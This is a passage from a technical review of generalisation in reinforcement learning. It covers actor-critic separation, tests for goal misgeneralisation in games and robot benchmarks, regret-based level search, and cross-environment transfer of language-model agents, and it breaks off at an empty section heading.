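Garcin and colleagues measured what each network keeps by using mutual information, which says how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \ln \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

It is 0 if the variables are independent. With the natural logarithm, it is measured in nats. Identifying one of 200 equally likely levels takes $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$ nats, and 2 nats narrow the 200 candidates to about 27.

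They trained PPO agents with shared and with separate representations on 200 levels of each Procgen game, then estimated four quantities from 4,096 sampled time steps. Below, $Z$ is the set of features at one step and $Z'$ is the set at the next. The percentages compare each separate network with the shared one.

| Measure | What a high value makes possible | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(Z;L)$, level | recognising the training level | −20% | +35% |
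| $I(Z;V)$, value | predicting future reward | +37% | +41% |
| $I((Z,Z');A)$, action | inferring which action the agent took between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| $I(Z;Z')$, succession | telling consecutive moments from unrelated ones | −96% | +324% |

The separate actor carried less information about the level and almost none about which states follow which. This resembles the assembly line, where knowing that the current part is defective doesn't help predict whether the next one is. The critic carried more of both kinds of information, as expected, because the value of each state depends on the values of the states that follow.

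The action and succession measures also indicate how much information about the environment the features retain. Garcin and colleagues prove that if both measures are as high for the features as for the full state, the features keep the Markov property, meaning the current features and action are enough to predict the next features. Separation raised one of these measures and lowered the other in each network. A trained actor or critic reused as a model of the environment is therefore likely to be incomplete.

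Separate networks also scored better than a shared network, even when the shared network had four times as many parameters. But the training schedules differed: the separate critic made nine passes over each batch of data and the separate actor made one, while the shared network made three for both jobs. The actor's level information also did not drop in every case. As a share of the level information available in the observations, it fell from 65% to 52% in PPO but rose from 70% to 76% in PPG.

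Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, took the idea further by telling the critic which level it was in while hiding this from the actor. A critic that can't tell two levels apart can only predict an average of their values. In their smallest example, an easy and a hard level share one state. Action 1 is better in both, giving a reward of 1 instead of 0.9 in the easy level and 0.2 instead of 0 in the hard one. As the actor comes to prefer action 1, the critic's prediction approaches the average, 0.6. The wrong action in the easy level then looks 0.3 better than expected, and the right action in the hard one looks 0.4 worse. For a fixed policy these errors average out, but the policy changes with every update, so they can make learning slower and less steady.

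Two versions of this critic raised the average normalised return on unseen Procgen levels by 21.2% and 40.8%, but the gain may be smaller over a well-tuned agent. The baseline scored only 5.76 on CoinRun, while Raileanu and Fergus reported 8.6 for PPO after the same number of training levels and steps. In BipedalWalker, where a simulated robot walks over varied terrain, Liu and colleagues also tried giving the actor the terrain's number, and returns fell sharply on both training and test terrains. This supports Raileanu and Fergus's view that level information helps the critic and harms the actor.

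All these tests used new levels with the old goal. Separating the actor and critic isn't enough to prepare an agent for a new reward, because the critic still merges distance and reward into one number and nothing in training makes the actor keep features for other goals.

### A bound on the generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the difference between an agent's average return on its training levels and its average return on all levels. Garcin and colleagues adapt a bound on it from Bertran and colleagues:

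$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A;L)}.$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $Z_A$ is the actor's features, and every value lies between $-D/2$ and $D/2$. The original bound uses the policy's information about the levels. The actor computes its actions from its features, so the policy can't contain more of this information than the features do. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) had used the same step to estimate the policy's level information from a shared representation.

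For $D = 10$ and 2 nats of level information, 200 training levels give a bound of $\sqrt{2 \times 100/200 \times 2} \approx 1.41$, and 2,000 levels give 0.45. If the actor's level information instead drops by 20%, from 2 nats to 1.6, the bound with 200 levels falls only to 1.26. By this formula, collecting ten times as many levels lowers the bound far more than separating the networks does.

If the actor had no information about the level, there would be no gap, but even an optimal actor can't always avoid having some. On the assembly line, some levels have more defective parts than others, so how often the actor is in its "reject" state reveals something about the level.

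The formula is better as a guide to what matters than as a guarantee. Identifying one level among 200 takes at most 5.3 nats of information, so for $D = 10$ the bound cannot exceed 2.3. Yet the PPO agents that Raileanu and Fergus trained on 200 levels of Maze, where the maximum return per episode is 10, averaged 9.1 on those levels and 5.5 on new ones, a gap of 3.6. Subtracting 5 from every value fits them into the required range without changing the gap, and a discount of 0.999 is too close to 1 to explain the excess. The likely reason is that the bound of Bertran and colleagues uses a different quantity, the information that a trained policy contains about its whole set of training levels, and holds on average over random draws of that set. A policy can contain far more information about 200 levels together than its features reveal about which one it is playing.

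### Should the actor learn to predict value?

PPG teaches the actor to predict values, and it generalises well. According to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the two best teams for generalisation in a 2020 Procgen competition both used variants of it. This conflicts with the idea that value prediction fills the actor's features with details of particular levels, which should make it generalise worse.

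PPG alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, the actor and critic learn in separate networks. In the auxiliary phase, the actor's network learns to predict values from all the data collected since the previous auxiliary phase, with a penalty for changing its choice of actions. Cobbe and colleagues found that PPG performed worse when auxiliary phases were too frequent. A version with a single network worked almost as well, as long as value prediction could change the shared features only in the auxiliary phase.

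Garcin and colleagues propose reconciling the results by distinguishing information about value that holds in every level, such as the danger of standing next to an enemy, from information that holds in only one, such as the link between a blue background and a long level. A small batch of recent data covers few situations, so a network can fit it by memorising details. In their setup, PPG's auxiliary phase used 32 times as much data as an ordinary PPO update. When they varied the amount of data, the actor's information about the level rose mainly with the number of extra updates, while scores and information about value improved only with large, diverse batches. They suggest that the actor benefits from any information that holds across levels, and that it matters less whether the information is about values or dynamics.

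Garcin and colleagues found that PPO improved with separate networks and no value prediction in the actor, which is still hard to reconcile with the earlier failures of separate networks. The critic's nine passes may partly explain the discrepancy. The same study found that adding advantage prediction to the actor made no noticeable difference, even though it is central to IDAAC.

Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, kept a shared network for the actor and critic but changed how the critic was trained. They checked whether an update that reduces the critic's error in one state also reduces it in others. This happened less as the number of training levels grew, which suggests that the critic was memorising individual states. Their method updates the critic less often and on more data than the actor. It reduced memorisation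 and improved the agent's scores on both training and unseen levels, so fully separating the networks is not the only remedy.

### The critic's influence on the agent's experience

Garcin and colleagues found that the actor's features contained 37% more information about value after the actor and critic were separated. This seems odd, because the actor no longer shared anything with a network that predicted value. The only remaining link was the critic's advantage estimates, which determine how the actor's policy changes.

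The actor extracted 90% of the value information in its observations, about the same share as with a shared network (89%). But the observations contained more of this information than before, apparently because the critic's estimates had steered the agent towards situations where values were easier to predict.

Garcin and colleagues gave the critic an additional objective, MICo, which arranges its features so that states with different values lie far apart. In most cases, the agent's observations then contained more information about value, and performance generally got worse. When they used MICo in PPO's critic and advantage prediction in its actor, the value information in the observations fell and performance rose sharply, although neither change had helped on its own. A critic with its own network can therefore tie the agent to one task, because its predictions for the current reward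 influence which parts of the environment the agent visits and learns about.

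## Testing whether an agent has mixed up environment and task

Mixing up the environment and the task doesn't lower an agent's score on its training levels, so a tester needs other situations where it hurts performance. One approach is to change the agent's surroundings and watch what it does. Another is to keep only its representation and measure how fast a new agent can learn a different goal with it.

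Watching behavior works best in this order:

1. List every feature that went together with reward in training.
2. Change these features one at a time: move the goal, change the scenery, change the dynamics. Then change them in pairs.
3. After each change, record whether the agent still acts competently and, separately, whether it reaches the goal.
4. Compare the results with those of an agent that cannot see the goal.

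### Listing what went together with reward

When the corridor's coin is always in cell 5 and the agent always starts in cell 3, the agent may have learned to rely on the coin, cell 5, the wall on the right, the action "right" or the number of steps since the start.

Testers can easily leave something off the list. In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) recounts an earlier finding that agents trained on Pong use the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence an agent's decisions, had not exposed this because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent that plays properly. The agents' scores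 fell only when researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved.

### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose three agents have trained in the corridor. One outputs "right" in every state, one goes to cell 5 and stays there, and one goes to the coin and stays there. Starting from cell 3, they earn these returns:

| Test | Always "right" | Go to cell 5 | Go to the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
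| Coin moved to cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Two cells added on the right, coin still in cell 5 | 0.81 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Two cells added on the right, coin in cell 7 | 6.561 | 0 | 6.561 |

Both faulty agents fail when the coin is moved, so that test doesn't show which fault an agent has. Lengthening the corridor changes only the environment, and it does distinguish the two, because the agent that always outputs "right" walks past the coin. That agent gets a perfect score when both changes are made together, as it did when the controls and the goal were both reversed, so each change should be tested alone first.

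An agent can pass the test only if it can perceive that the goal has changed. *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of modified Atari games, can change a game's visuals, dynamics or rewards. In Kangaroo, for instance, the player normally has to rescue a young kangaroo, but a tester can give more reward for punching monkeys. The screen does not show this change, so an agent that continues the rescue has not shown that it mixes up the environment and the task. A hidden change of reward only makes sense in a test that lets the agent learn from the new rewards.

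Changes can also make a game harder, and then a lower score may only reflect the added difficulty. Blüml and colleagues avoided this by mostly using variations that are no harder for people. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, they stopped all the cars. In Space Invaders, they moved the player's shields sideways by one or three pixels. Across about 30 variations of 17 games, every type of agent they tested lost performance. They also had 128 people each practise one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then play the original and a variation for 15 minutes apiece. The people adapted far better than the agents.

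These drops show that the agents relied on something that changed, but not that they had the wrong goal. The Pong agent still tries to return the ball, but it is wrong about where the ball is, which is a fact about the environment.

### Recording competence and goal separately

A tester can tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill by scoring each run twice, once with the intended reward and once with the reward for a suspected proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this on maze levels where pursuing the proxy could reduce the intended reward the agent earned. The agents that failed there still earned a lot of proxy reward, which shows that they could find their way around a maze. If both scores had been low, the agents would have lacked the skill or pursued some other goal.

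Some of the test mazes had no solution, so even a perfect agent would have fallen short of the maximum. For a realistic upper limit, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used agents trained only on the same kind of levels as the test. They also placed the cheese in each of 122 positions in a single maze, keeping the walls and starting position fixed. Colouring each square by the agent's average return when the cheese is there shows where the agent finds the cheese and where it fails, which an average over random mazes would hide.

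When a test offers a choice between two objects, "neither" should count as a separate result. Brown and Young also recorded how often their agents reached neither object within 200 steps. Without that number, a lost agent can look like one with no preference.

### Comparing with an agent that cannot see the goal

An agent can often reach the goal without looking for it. If the coin is equally likely to be in any of the corridor's five cells, an agent that starts in cell 3 and always goes right touches it 60% of the time. The agent therefore looks moderately successful if the test only counts contact with the coin. But its average return is only 2.0 out of a possible 8.84, because it walks past the coin when the coin is in cell 3 or 4.

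Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun training, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. They then tested the agent on 50,000 new levels with the coin in random places, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. From this figure alone, the agent seems either to have partly learned to seek coins or to seek them but often die on the way.

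For comparison, they ran a simple program that takes no input from the screen and switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels, only 3.63 percentage points less than the trained agent. With 50,000 levels, chance in the choice of levels accounts for only about 0.3 points of that difference, so the agent's advantage is real. But Armstrong and colleagues thought it plausible that the agent did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck, rather than to seek the coin. When they watched it play, it ran past coins. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it.

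The comparison would be more precise if the blind agent were as good at dodging monsters as the trained one. A tester could do this by hiding the coin from the trained agent, as Shah and colleagues did, but hiding it can itself confuse the agent. Training a second agent that never sees the coin avoids this problem but requires another training run.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested their own remedy, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). After the usual training, their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, mainly by going right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each without receiving any reward. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, corresponding to "go to the right" and "get the coin". A person could then look at one typical high-scoring image for each and pick the correct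 function. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Advantage over moving right |
|---|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% | – |
| Standard training | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

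The best ACE agent turned back for a coin in the same level where the standard agent had stayed at the wall, so it seemed to have learned the intended goal. But unlike the standard agent, it had practised on levels like those in the test, and a person had told it which goal was right, though nothing in the game showed this. None of the four agents trained with real rewards on moved coins, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 28% comes from levels that are simply hard. ACE is proprietary, so the result is difficult to check. The percentages are not comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who scored their agents differently.

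### Robots that ignore their instructions

Newer benchmarks apply similar tests to vision-language-action models, robot controllers that receive camera images and a written instruction. The instruction states the goal, so a tester can change the goal without changing the environment. Most of these models learned by imitating demonstrations, so their results are only indirect evidence about agents that learn from rewards. The tests work the same way for both.

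*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models in simulation, changing seven features one at a time. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, normally succeeded in 97.1% of attempts. Changing the robot's starting pose lowered its success rate by 59.9 percentage points. Rewording the instruction lowered it by only 15.6 points, possibly because the model made little use of the instruction. On one of the four sets of tasks, it did about as well with no instruction at all. When it was told to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero, and models given a new target tended to keep pursuing the old one.

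Fei and colleagues concluded that the models rely more on what they see than on the instruction. As in the corridor, a model can learn what to do from the scene alone if that scene nearly always comes with the same instruction in training. Reinforcement learning made little difference here. RIPT-VLA, which was trained with it, scored within three points of OpenVLA-OFT after each of the seven changes.

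*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) is another benchmark, with 28 tasks and 19 kinds of change. Four of these affect the instruction: they paraphrase it, remove it, replace it with random words, or replace it with an instruction from a different task. A model called ACT performed almost equally well under all four, and Morgan and colleagues suspect it ignores the instruction. On two-armed tasks, another model, π0.5, lost 63.6% of its success rate with a paraphrase and 87.8% with an instruction from a different task.

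A robot that receives a different instruction should stop doing the original task, so the larger drop is not necessarily the worse result, and ACT's steady score is a bad sign. The drop after a paraphrase is a failure, since the goal had not changed. The 87.8% drop does not prove that π0.5 follows instructions, because random words had an even larger effect. To check whether a robot follows instructions, a tester has to ask for something else that is possible in the same scene and see whether the robot does it, as Fei and colleagues did with the tomato sauce. It also helps if the robot is already competent. Under normal conditions, π0.5 succeeded in only 12.6% of attempts at the two-armed tasks, against 44.5% for ACT.

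Fei and colleagues went on to change features in pairs. Let $s_0$ be the success rate with no change, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ the rates with one change each. If the changes do not interact, the success rate with both is

$$s_{AB} = \frac{s_A\, s_B}{s_0}.$$

For example, if the success rate is 90% normally and 60% after either change, it should be 40% after both. Fei and colleagues state this condition as zero covariance between the two changes among successful attempts. They tested pairs drawn from six changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each, and the joint results were consistently worse than this rule predicts. So a tester cannot work out how an agent will handle two changes together from its results on each one separately.

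A good result also applies only to the features that the testers varied. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a new robot model on the same benchmark. The model's success rate fell by 1.6 points when the lighting changed, 1.1 when the background changed and 0.5 with sensor noise. It fell by 21.3 points when the layout of the objects changed, and by 78.8 points, to 9.8%, when the camera moved. If the tests had covered only lighting, background and sensor noise, the model would have looked robust.

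### Learning a new goal on a frozen representation

An agent that fails these tests may still have learned features that would be useful for another goal. To check, a tester copies the layers that compute the representation and freezes their weights. The tester then trains a new value function on top of these layers for the new goal, starting from random weights because the old value function would still favour actions that served the old goal. If the agent learns faster this way than one trained from scratch, the representation has transferred.

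Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test in a maze of 15 by 15 cells. The agent saw an image that showed its own position but not the goal's. They trained 150 representations on one goal, then tested each on all 173 possible goal positions, which changed the task but not the environment. They compared the results with an agent that learned from scratch and with two other baselines, neither of which was competitive. One used a frozen network with random weights, to check whether training improved the representation at all. The other fed the image directly into the new value function, to check whether that small network could solve the problem on its own.

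No representation beat learning from scratch when the value function built on it was linear, meaning a weighted sum of the features, but many did when the value function was a small network with two hidden layers.

For example, suppose the corridor is represented by a single feature, the cell number, and the new goal is cell 3. The values from left to right are 8.1, 9, 10, 9 and 8.1. A linear function of the cell number can't fit these values because it can't peak in the middle, but a small network can compute the distance from cell 3 and get every value right. The feature identifies the cell, so the linear test fails only because of how the information is encoded. If the representation instead comes from a critic that has merged cells 1 and 5, no network that uses it can distinguish them. Testing with both a linear and a non-linear value function helps to separate these cases.

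The distance between the old goal and the new one mattered too. Many representations that used ReLU, a standard activation function, helped with goals close to the original but did worse than starting from scratch on distant ones. Representations that used the fuzzy tiling activation, which spreads each number over 20 bins and leaves most of them at zero, did almost equally well on near and distant goals. This difference would not have shown up in tests on nearby goals alone. The ReLU representations transferred best when the agent had also learned values for five other goals during training. Training them to predict the coming reward generally didn't help.

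In *How Transferable Are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, Tyo and Lipton (2020) moved layers between games, which changes the environment and the task together. They trained agents on Berzerk, Krull and River Raid, copied the first two or four of each agent's five layers into new agents, and either froze the copied layers or let them keep learning. Across 111 trials, copied layers made little difference on Berzerk, generally helped on Krull and generally hurt on River Raid. Two frozen layers from Berzerk helped an agent learn Krull, but two from Krull gave no benefit on Berzerk. The study covered only three games, with three runs per condition, and Tyo and Lipton call their conclusions preliminary.

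Their strangest result came when they froze four layers from an agent that played River Raid well and trained only a new last layer on the same game. The new agent never learned to play, even though the original agent had played well with the same features. A failed test can therefore mean that training didn't find a solution that the features allow. Letting the copied layers keep learning generally worked better, but that makes it harder to tell how much the original representation contributed.

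Passing the frozen test doesn't show that the agent will pursue a new goal, because its policy can ignore features that its representation contains. Suppose the corridor agent's network represents both its own cell and the coin's, but its actor outputs "right" regardless. A new value function trained on the frozen features could quickly learn to value cell 1 when the coin is there, but the original agent would still walk to cell 5. A designer can use the frozen test to judge whether the network is worth reusing for a new goal, but must still move the coin and watch the agent to learn what it will do without retraining.

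## Choosing training environments and goals that vary independently

An agent that runs past a moved coin is following a rule that worked in every level it trained on. The most direct remedy is to train it on levels where that rule fails.

In CoinRun, the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, so going right always earns the maximum reward. Adding more levels like these doesn't help the agent distinguish "go right" from "reach the coin". It needs levels where the two goals require different actions.

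Placing the coin at random in 2% of the levels, the share that was enough in CoinRun, gives about 2,000 levels that can separate the goals. The share matters because it determines how much reward the agent loses on average by always going right, and the number matters because it affects whether the agent can memorise the exceptions. With only 50 levels, 2% would be a single exception, and the agent could recognise that level by its colour, go left there and go right everywhere else. Memorising 2,000 exceptions is probably much harder than learning to look for the coin.

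### Placing the goal at random

The simplest way to get such levels is to have the level generator place the goal at random. Researchers call this domain randomisation when all training levels come from one fixed random distribution. It needs no change to the learning algorithm, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues could train a maze agent this way in about 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

It is hard to know how many exceptional levels to include. In the maze where cheese usually lay on a dish, the agent's observation repeated the dish's position in six layers but showed the cheese's position in only one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the dish a single layer too, random training became fairly robust even with few exceptional levels. The share of exceptional levels needed therefore depends on how easily the network detects the proxy, which is hard to predict.

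Longer training can partly make up for a shortage of exceptional levels. When 0.1% of levels in the dish maze were exceptional, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. When exceptions were rarer, agents trained on random levels for 1.5 billion steps were still less robust than agents trained for 200 million steps with most of the methods that search for the agent's failures.

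The training set needs both ordinary and exceptional levels. Agents that trained only on exceptional mazes, with ten keys and three chests, did worse in ordinary mazes, with three keys and ten chests, because they had never seen keys in short supply.

Variation can also make learning harder without helping the agent separate the environment from the task. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) built 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, some with random noise in the dynamics. They trained some agents in a noisy game and others in the original, then tested both in the noisy game. In several variants, the agents trained in the original scored higher. The same happened when the variants changed how the ghosts or the computer's paddle moved instead of adding noise.

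Bono and colleagues found that agents trained without noise did as well as or better than agents trained with it when both had tried much the same actions in the same situations. They did worse when their training left out situations that came up in the noisy game. This is a reason not to add noise to the dynamics just for variety. All the agents kept the same goal, and most stored their values in a table, so the result doesn't count against moving the coin.

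### Crossing environments with goals

A designer can also choose a set of environments and a set of goals and train on many combinations of the two. Suppose the corridor's walls come in five colours and the coin can be in any of five cells. If each colour always goes with one cell, the agent can find the coin by looking at the walls. If each colour goes with two cells, equally often, an agent that looks only at the walls will pick the right cell at most half the time. This uses 10 of the 25 combinations for training and leaves 15 to test whether the agent can find the coin when a familiar colour is paired with a new cell.

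The same approach could help robots that ignore their instructions. Training them on different instructions for the same scene would force them to use the words.

Adding a third feature with five values raises the number of combinations from 25 to 125, and each goal needs a reward function that works in every environment. Drawing each feature independently at random avoids having to build every combination, but some will then be rare or missing. The agent also needs some sign of which goal applies, such as a visible coin or an instruction. If it has to infer a hidden goal from its rewards, as in meta-reinforcement learning, the number of different rewards in training is a separate concern.

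Discarding unsolvable levels can reintroduce a correlation between the environment and the goal that the designer meant to remove. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18% of levels with cheese in the corner, but in only about 7% of levels with cheese placed anywhere at random, because a corner is easier to block. If a designer places the cheese at random and then discards the unsolvable mazes, the cheese will be in the corners less often than intended. It is safer to keep the cheese where it was first placed and redraw the walls until the maze is solvable.

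### Searching for levels where the agent fails

When exceptional levels are rare, a training method can look for them and use them more often. This requires a measure of failure. A low return won't do, because some levels are hard or impossible for any agent. Regret is a better measure. It is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

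where $\theta$ is the level. For an agent that starts in cell 3 of the corridor and always goes right, the regret depends on where the coin is:

| Coin in cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Return from always going right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Regret | 8.1 | 9 | 9 | 8.1 | 0 |

An adversary, here a program that picks training levels to maximise the agent's regret, would put the coin in cell 2 or 3 and never in cell 5. Once the agent learned to handle those positions, the adversary would move the coin to wherever the agent still did badly. The agent's aim is to make its worst-case regret as small as possible, which gives the minimax regret objective:

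$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a distribution over levels and $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average regret on it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this objective rules out goal misgeneralisation in the ideal case. A policy that can see which level it is in can act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum, the agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment. With returns between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the agent's average return is at most 0.05 below the best possible, however common the exceptional levels become. Ordinary training does not guarantee this when exceptional levels are rare in the training set.

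The designer doesn't have to know what the proxy is, but the proof requires that the adversary can choose exceptional levels and that the reward is correct in them. The
second condition is hard to meet because a reward function is most likely to contain mistakes in unusual situations. If the agent can't see everything about its level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee weakens by that amount. It also weakens if the adversary doesn't find the worst levels.

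### How the search worked in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods that approximate this adversary. Robust prioritised level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels where the agent's estimated regret is highest. It samples new levels to find candidates for the store but trains the agent only on stored levels. ACCEL does the same and also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall or the mouse's starting position. In the main experiments, these edits never moved the cheese, so ACCEL could produce variants of exceptional levels but could not turn an ordinary level into an exceptional one.

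Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. One estimate was the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level. The other was the exact best return, computed by a program that solved each maze, but this is only possible in simple environments.

In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, both methods produced agents that found the cheese elsewhere when only 1% of the sampled levels were exceptional, while random training needed about 10%. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three kinds of maze at every non-zero share of exceptional levels tested, down to 0.001%. At that share, an exceptional maze turns up about once in 100,000 draws, so keeping and copying it helps a great deal. When there were no exceptional levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them.

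The search roughly doubled the training time, to about 80 minutes in the cheese mazes, and it sometimes failed. In the keys-and-chests maze, ACCEL did worse than random training when it had to estimate regret from past returns. The same kind of estimate can fail in the corridor. If the coin is in cell 1 and the agent has always gone right, its highest and current returns are both 0. The estimated regret is therefore 0, although the true regret is 8.1, and the method discards a level the agent needs. Reaching the coin by chance would correct the estimate, but in a maze with many keys and few chests, the agent seldom did well by chance. Even agents that did well overall failed to find the cheese in some positions.

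Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried adversaries that picked levels by lowest return instead of by regret, and the results were much worse. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the stored levels in the corner maze were unsolvable. The agents received so little reward that they failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

These experiments are good evidence that searching for failures makes rare exceptions more useful, but they used small mazes, where the designers could generate millions of levels and calculate the best possible return in each one exactly. Whether the search would work as well for a robot or a web agent depends mostly on how well a designer can estimate regret there.

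### Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

A language-model agent reads an instruction and a description of its situation, then writes its next action. The instruction specifies the task, and the tools, websites or simulators are the environment. A designer can easily write thousands of instructions for one simulated shop, but building a second simulator is a lot of work. Training therefore tends to vary the task much more than the environment.

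In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of transfer in two Qwen2.5 language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Transfer within one environment was strong. Training the larger model only on the easier requests in WebShop, a simulated online shop, raised its success rate on the harder requests from 17.4% to 77.5%.

To measure transfer between environments, they trained each model in one of five environments and tested it in all five. Besides WebShop, these were ALFWorld (household chores), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a game) and BabyAI (a grid world). Scores in the training environment rose by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger, but scores in the other four rose by an average of only 3.3 and 3.4 points.

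Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because both environments reward good search queries. Training on BabyAI instead lowered it to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the agent had come to depend on the list and could no longer choose valid actions without it. The list had appeared with every successful action in training, much as the wall appeared with every coin in CoinRun. Leaving the list out of some training episodes should reduce this dependence, just as moving the coin does in CoinRun.

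Adding whole environments doesn't reliably remove such a habit. When the larger model trained on TextCraft and then on BabyAI, it scored 23.0 on WebShop, down from 38.3 after TextCraft alone. Training on several environments did work well for those environments. An agent that learned WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft and kept almost all of its WebShop score. Mixing all five environments gave results similar to training on them in sequence.

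### Which environments preserve other skills

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, asked which single environment is best to train on when the designer doesn't know where the agent will work. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target) and SciWorld (experiments in a simulated laboratory). The model failed almost completely in SciWorld at first, so they prepared one version of it with example runs from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained this version by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time. Its success rates, in per cent, were:

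| Training environment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Scores in the training environments (in bold) rose by 20 to 61 points, while all 12 of the others fell, even when the environments were similar. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving around rooms and handling objects, but training on ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score more than training on an abstract box puzzle did.

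Liu and colleagues ranked the training environments by how well training in each one preserved scores elsewhere. SciWorld came first, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Two properties seemed to explain the order, the amount of information in each state and the complexity of planning, and only SciWorld and Sokoban were high in both. The researchers measured state information by the average number of characters in a state's description, which was 1,572 for ALFWorld and between 2,851 and 3,114 for the others. They measured planning complexity by the average number of steps per attempt, counting each failure as the maximum of 50. WebShop averaged 33.9 steps and the others between 42.0 and 44.0.

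This is weak evidence, since almost any ranking of four environments will match some pair of properties. Liu and colleagues call it indicative rather than conclusive. The step count reflects both how much planning a task needs and how often the model failed.

A rival explanation is that environments where the agent learns less also do less harm. In a test of this explanation, an agent given twice as much training on Sokoban raised its score there by 68 points, more than the gain from training on ALFWorld. It still scored 36.9 on WebShop, against 30.5 for the agent trained on ALFWorld, but it fell to 9.7 on SciWorld, slightly below that agent's 10.0. So the amount learned in training may explain part of the damage, but not all of it.

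### Adding text that has nothing to do with the goal

A stronger test is to change one of the properties and see whether transfer improves. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to the agent's observations in half of its training attempts. In ALFWorld, for example, they might add that the wall is blue or that a monitor is showing a shopping page. They kept the goals, actions and rewards the same.

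They tried this while training on ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban, using both the prepared model and another that had practised briefly on WebShop. Of the 15 scores in other environments, 11 rose, three fell and one did not change, with an average gain of 2.8 points. The prepared model benefited most when it trained on WebShop, scoring 25.8 on ALFWorld with the extra text and 17.0 without it. That was the only one of the 15 scores to exceed the starting model's, so the method mostly reduced the damage from training and rarely produced new skill.

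This is probably because the irrelevant text varies independently of the reward, so the agent learns to pick out what matters for the instruction. But the experiment didn't include longer descriptions of relevant things for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the text's irrelevance or its length made the difference. A little irrelevant text had no noticeable effect, and too much made the training task hard to learn. Liu and colleagues recommend adding more until the training score drops significantly.

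Reasoning in words before each action mattered more in some cases. After training on ALFWorld without such reasoning, the prepared model scored 1.0 on WebShop, compared with 30.5 with reasoning. The example runs also limited the loss of performance in the environments they covered. Training on Sokoban lowered the prepared model's WebShop score from 38.3 to 34.0, but the unprepared model's score fell from 34.4 to 15.0. The pattern reversed on Sokoban, which the examples did not cover. Training on ALFWorld or WebShop lowered the prepared model's Sokoban score from 14.1 to 9.8 or 9.0, respectively, while the unprepared model's score rose slightly, from 12.5 to 14.0 or 12.8.

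### Where the two studies agree

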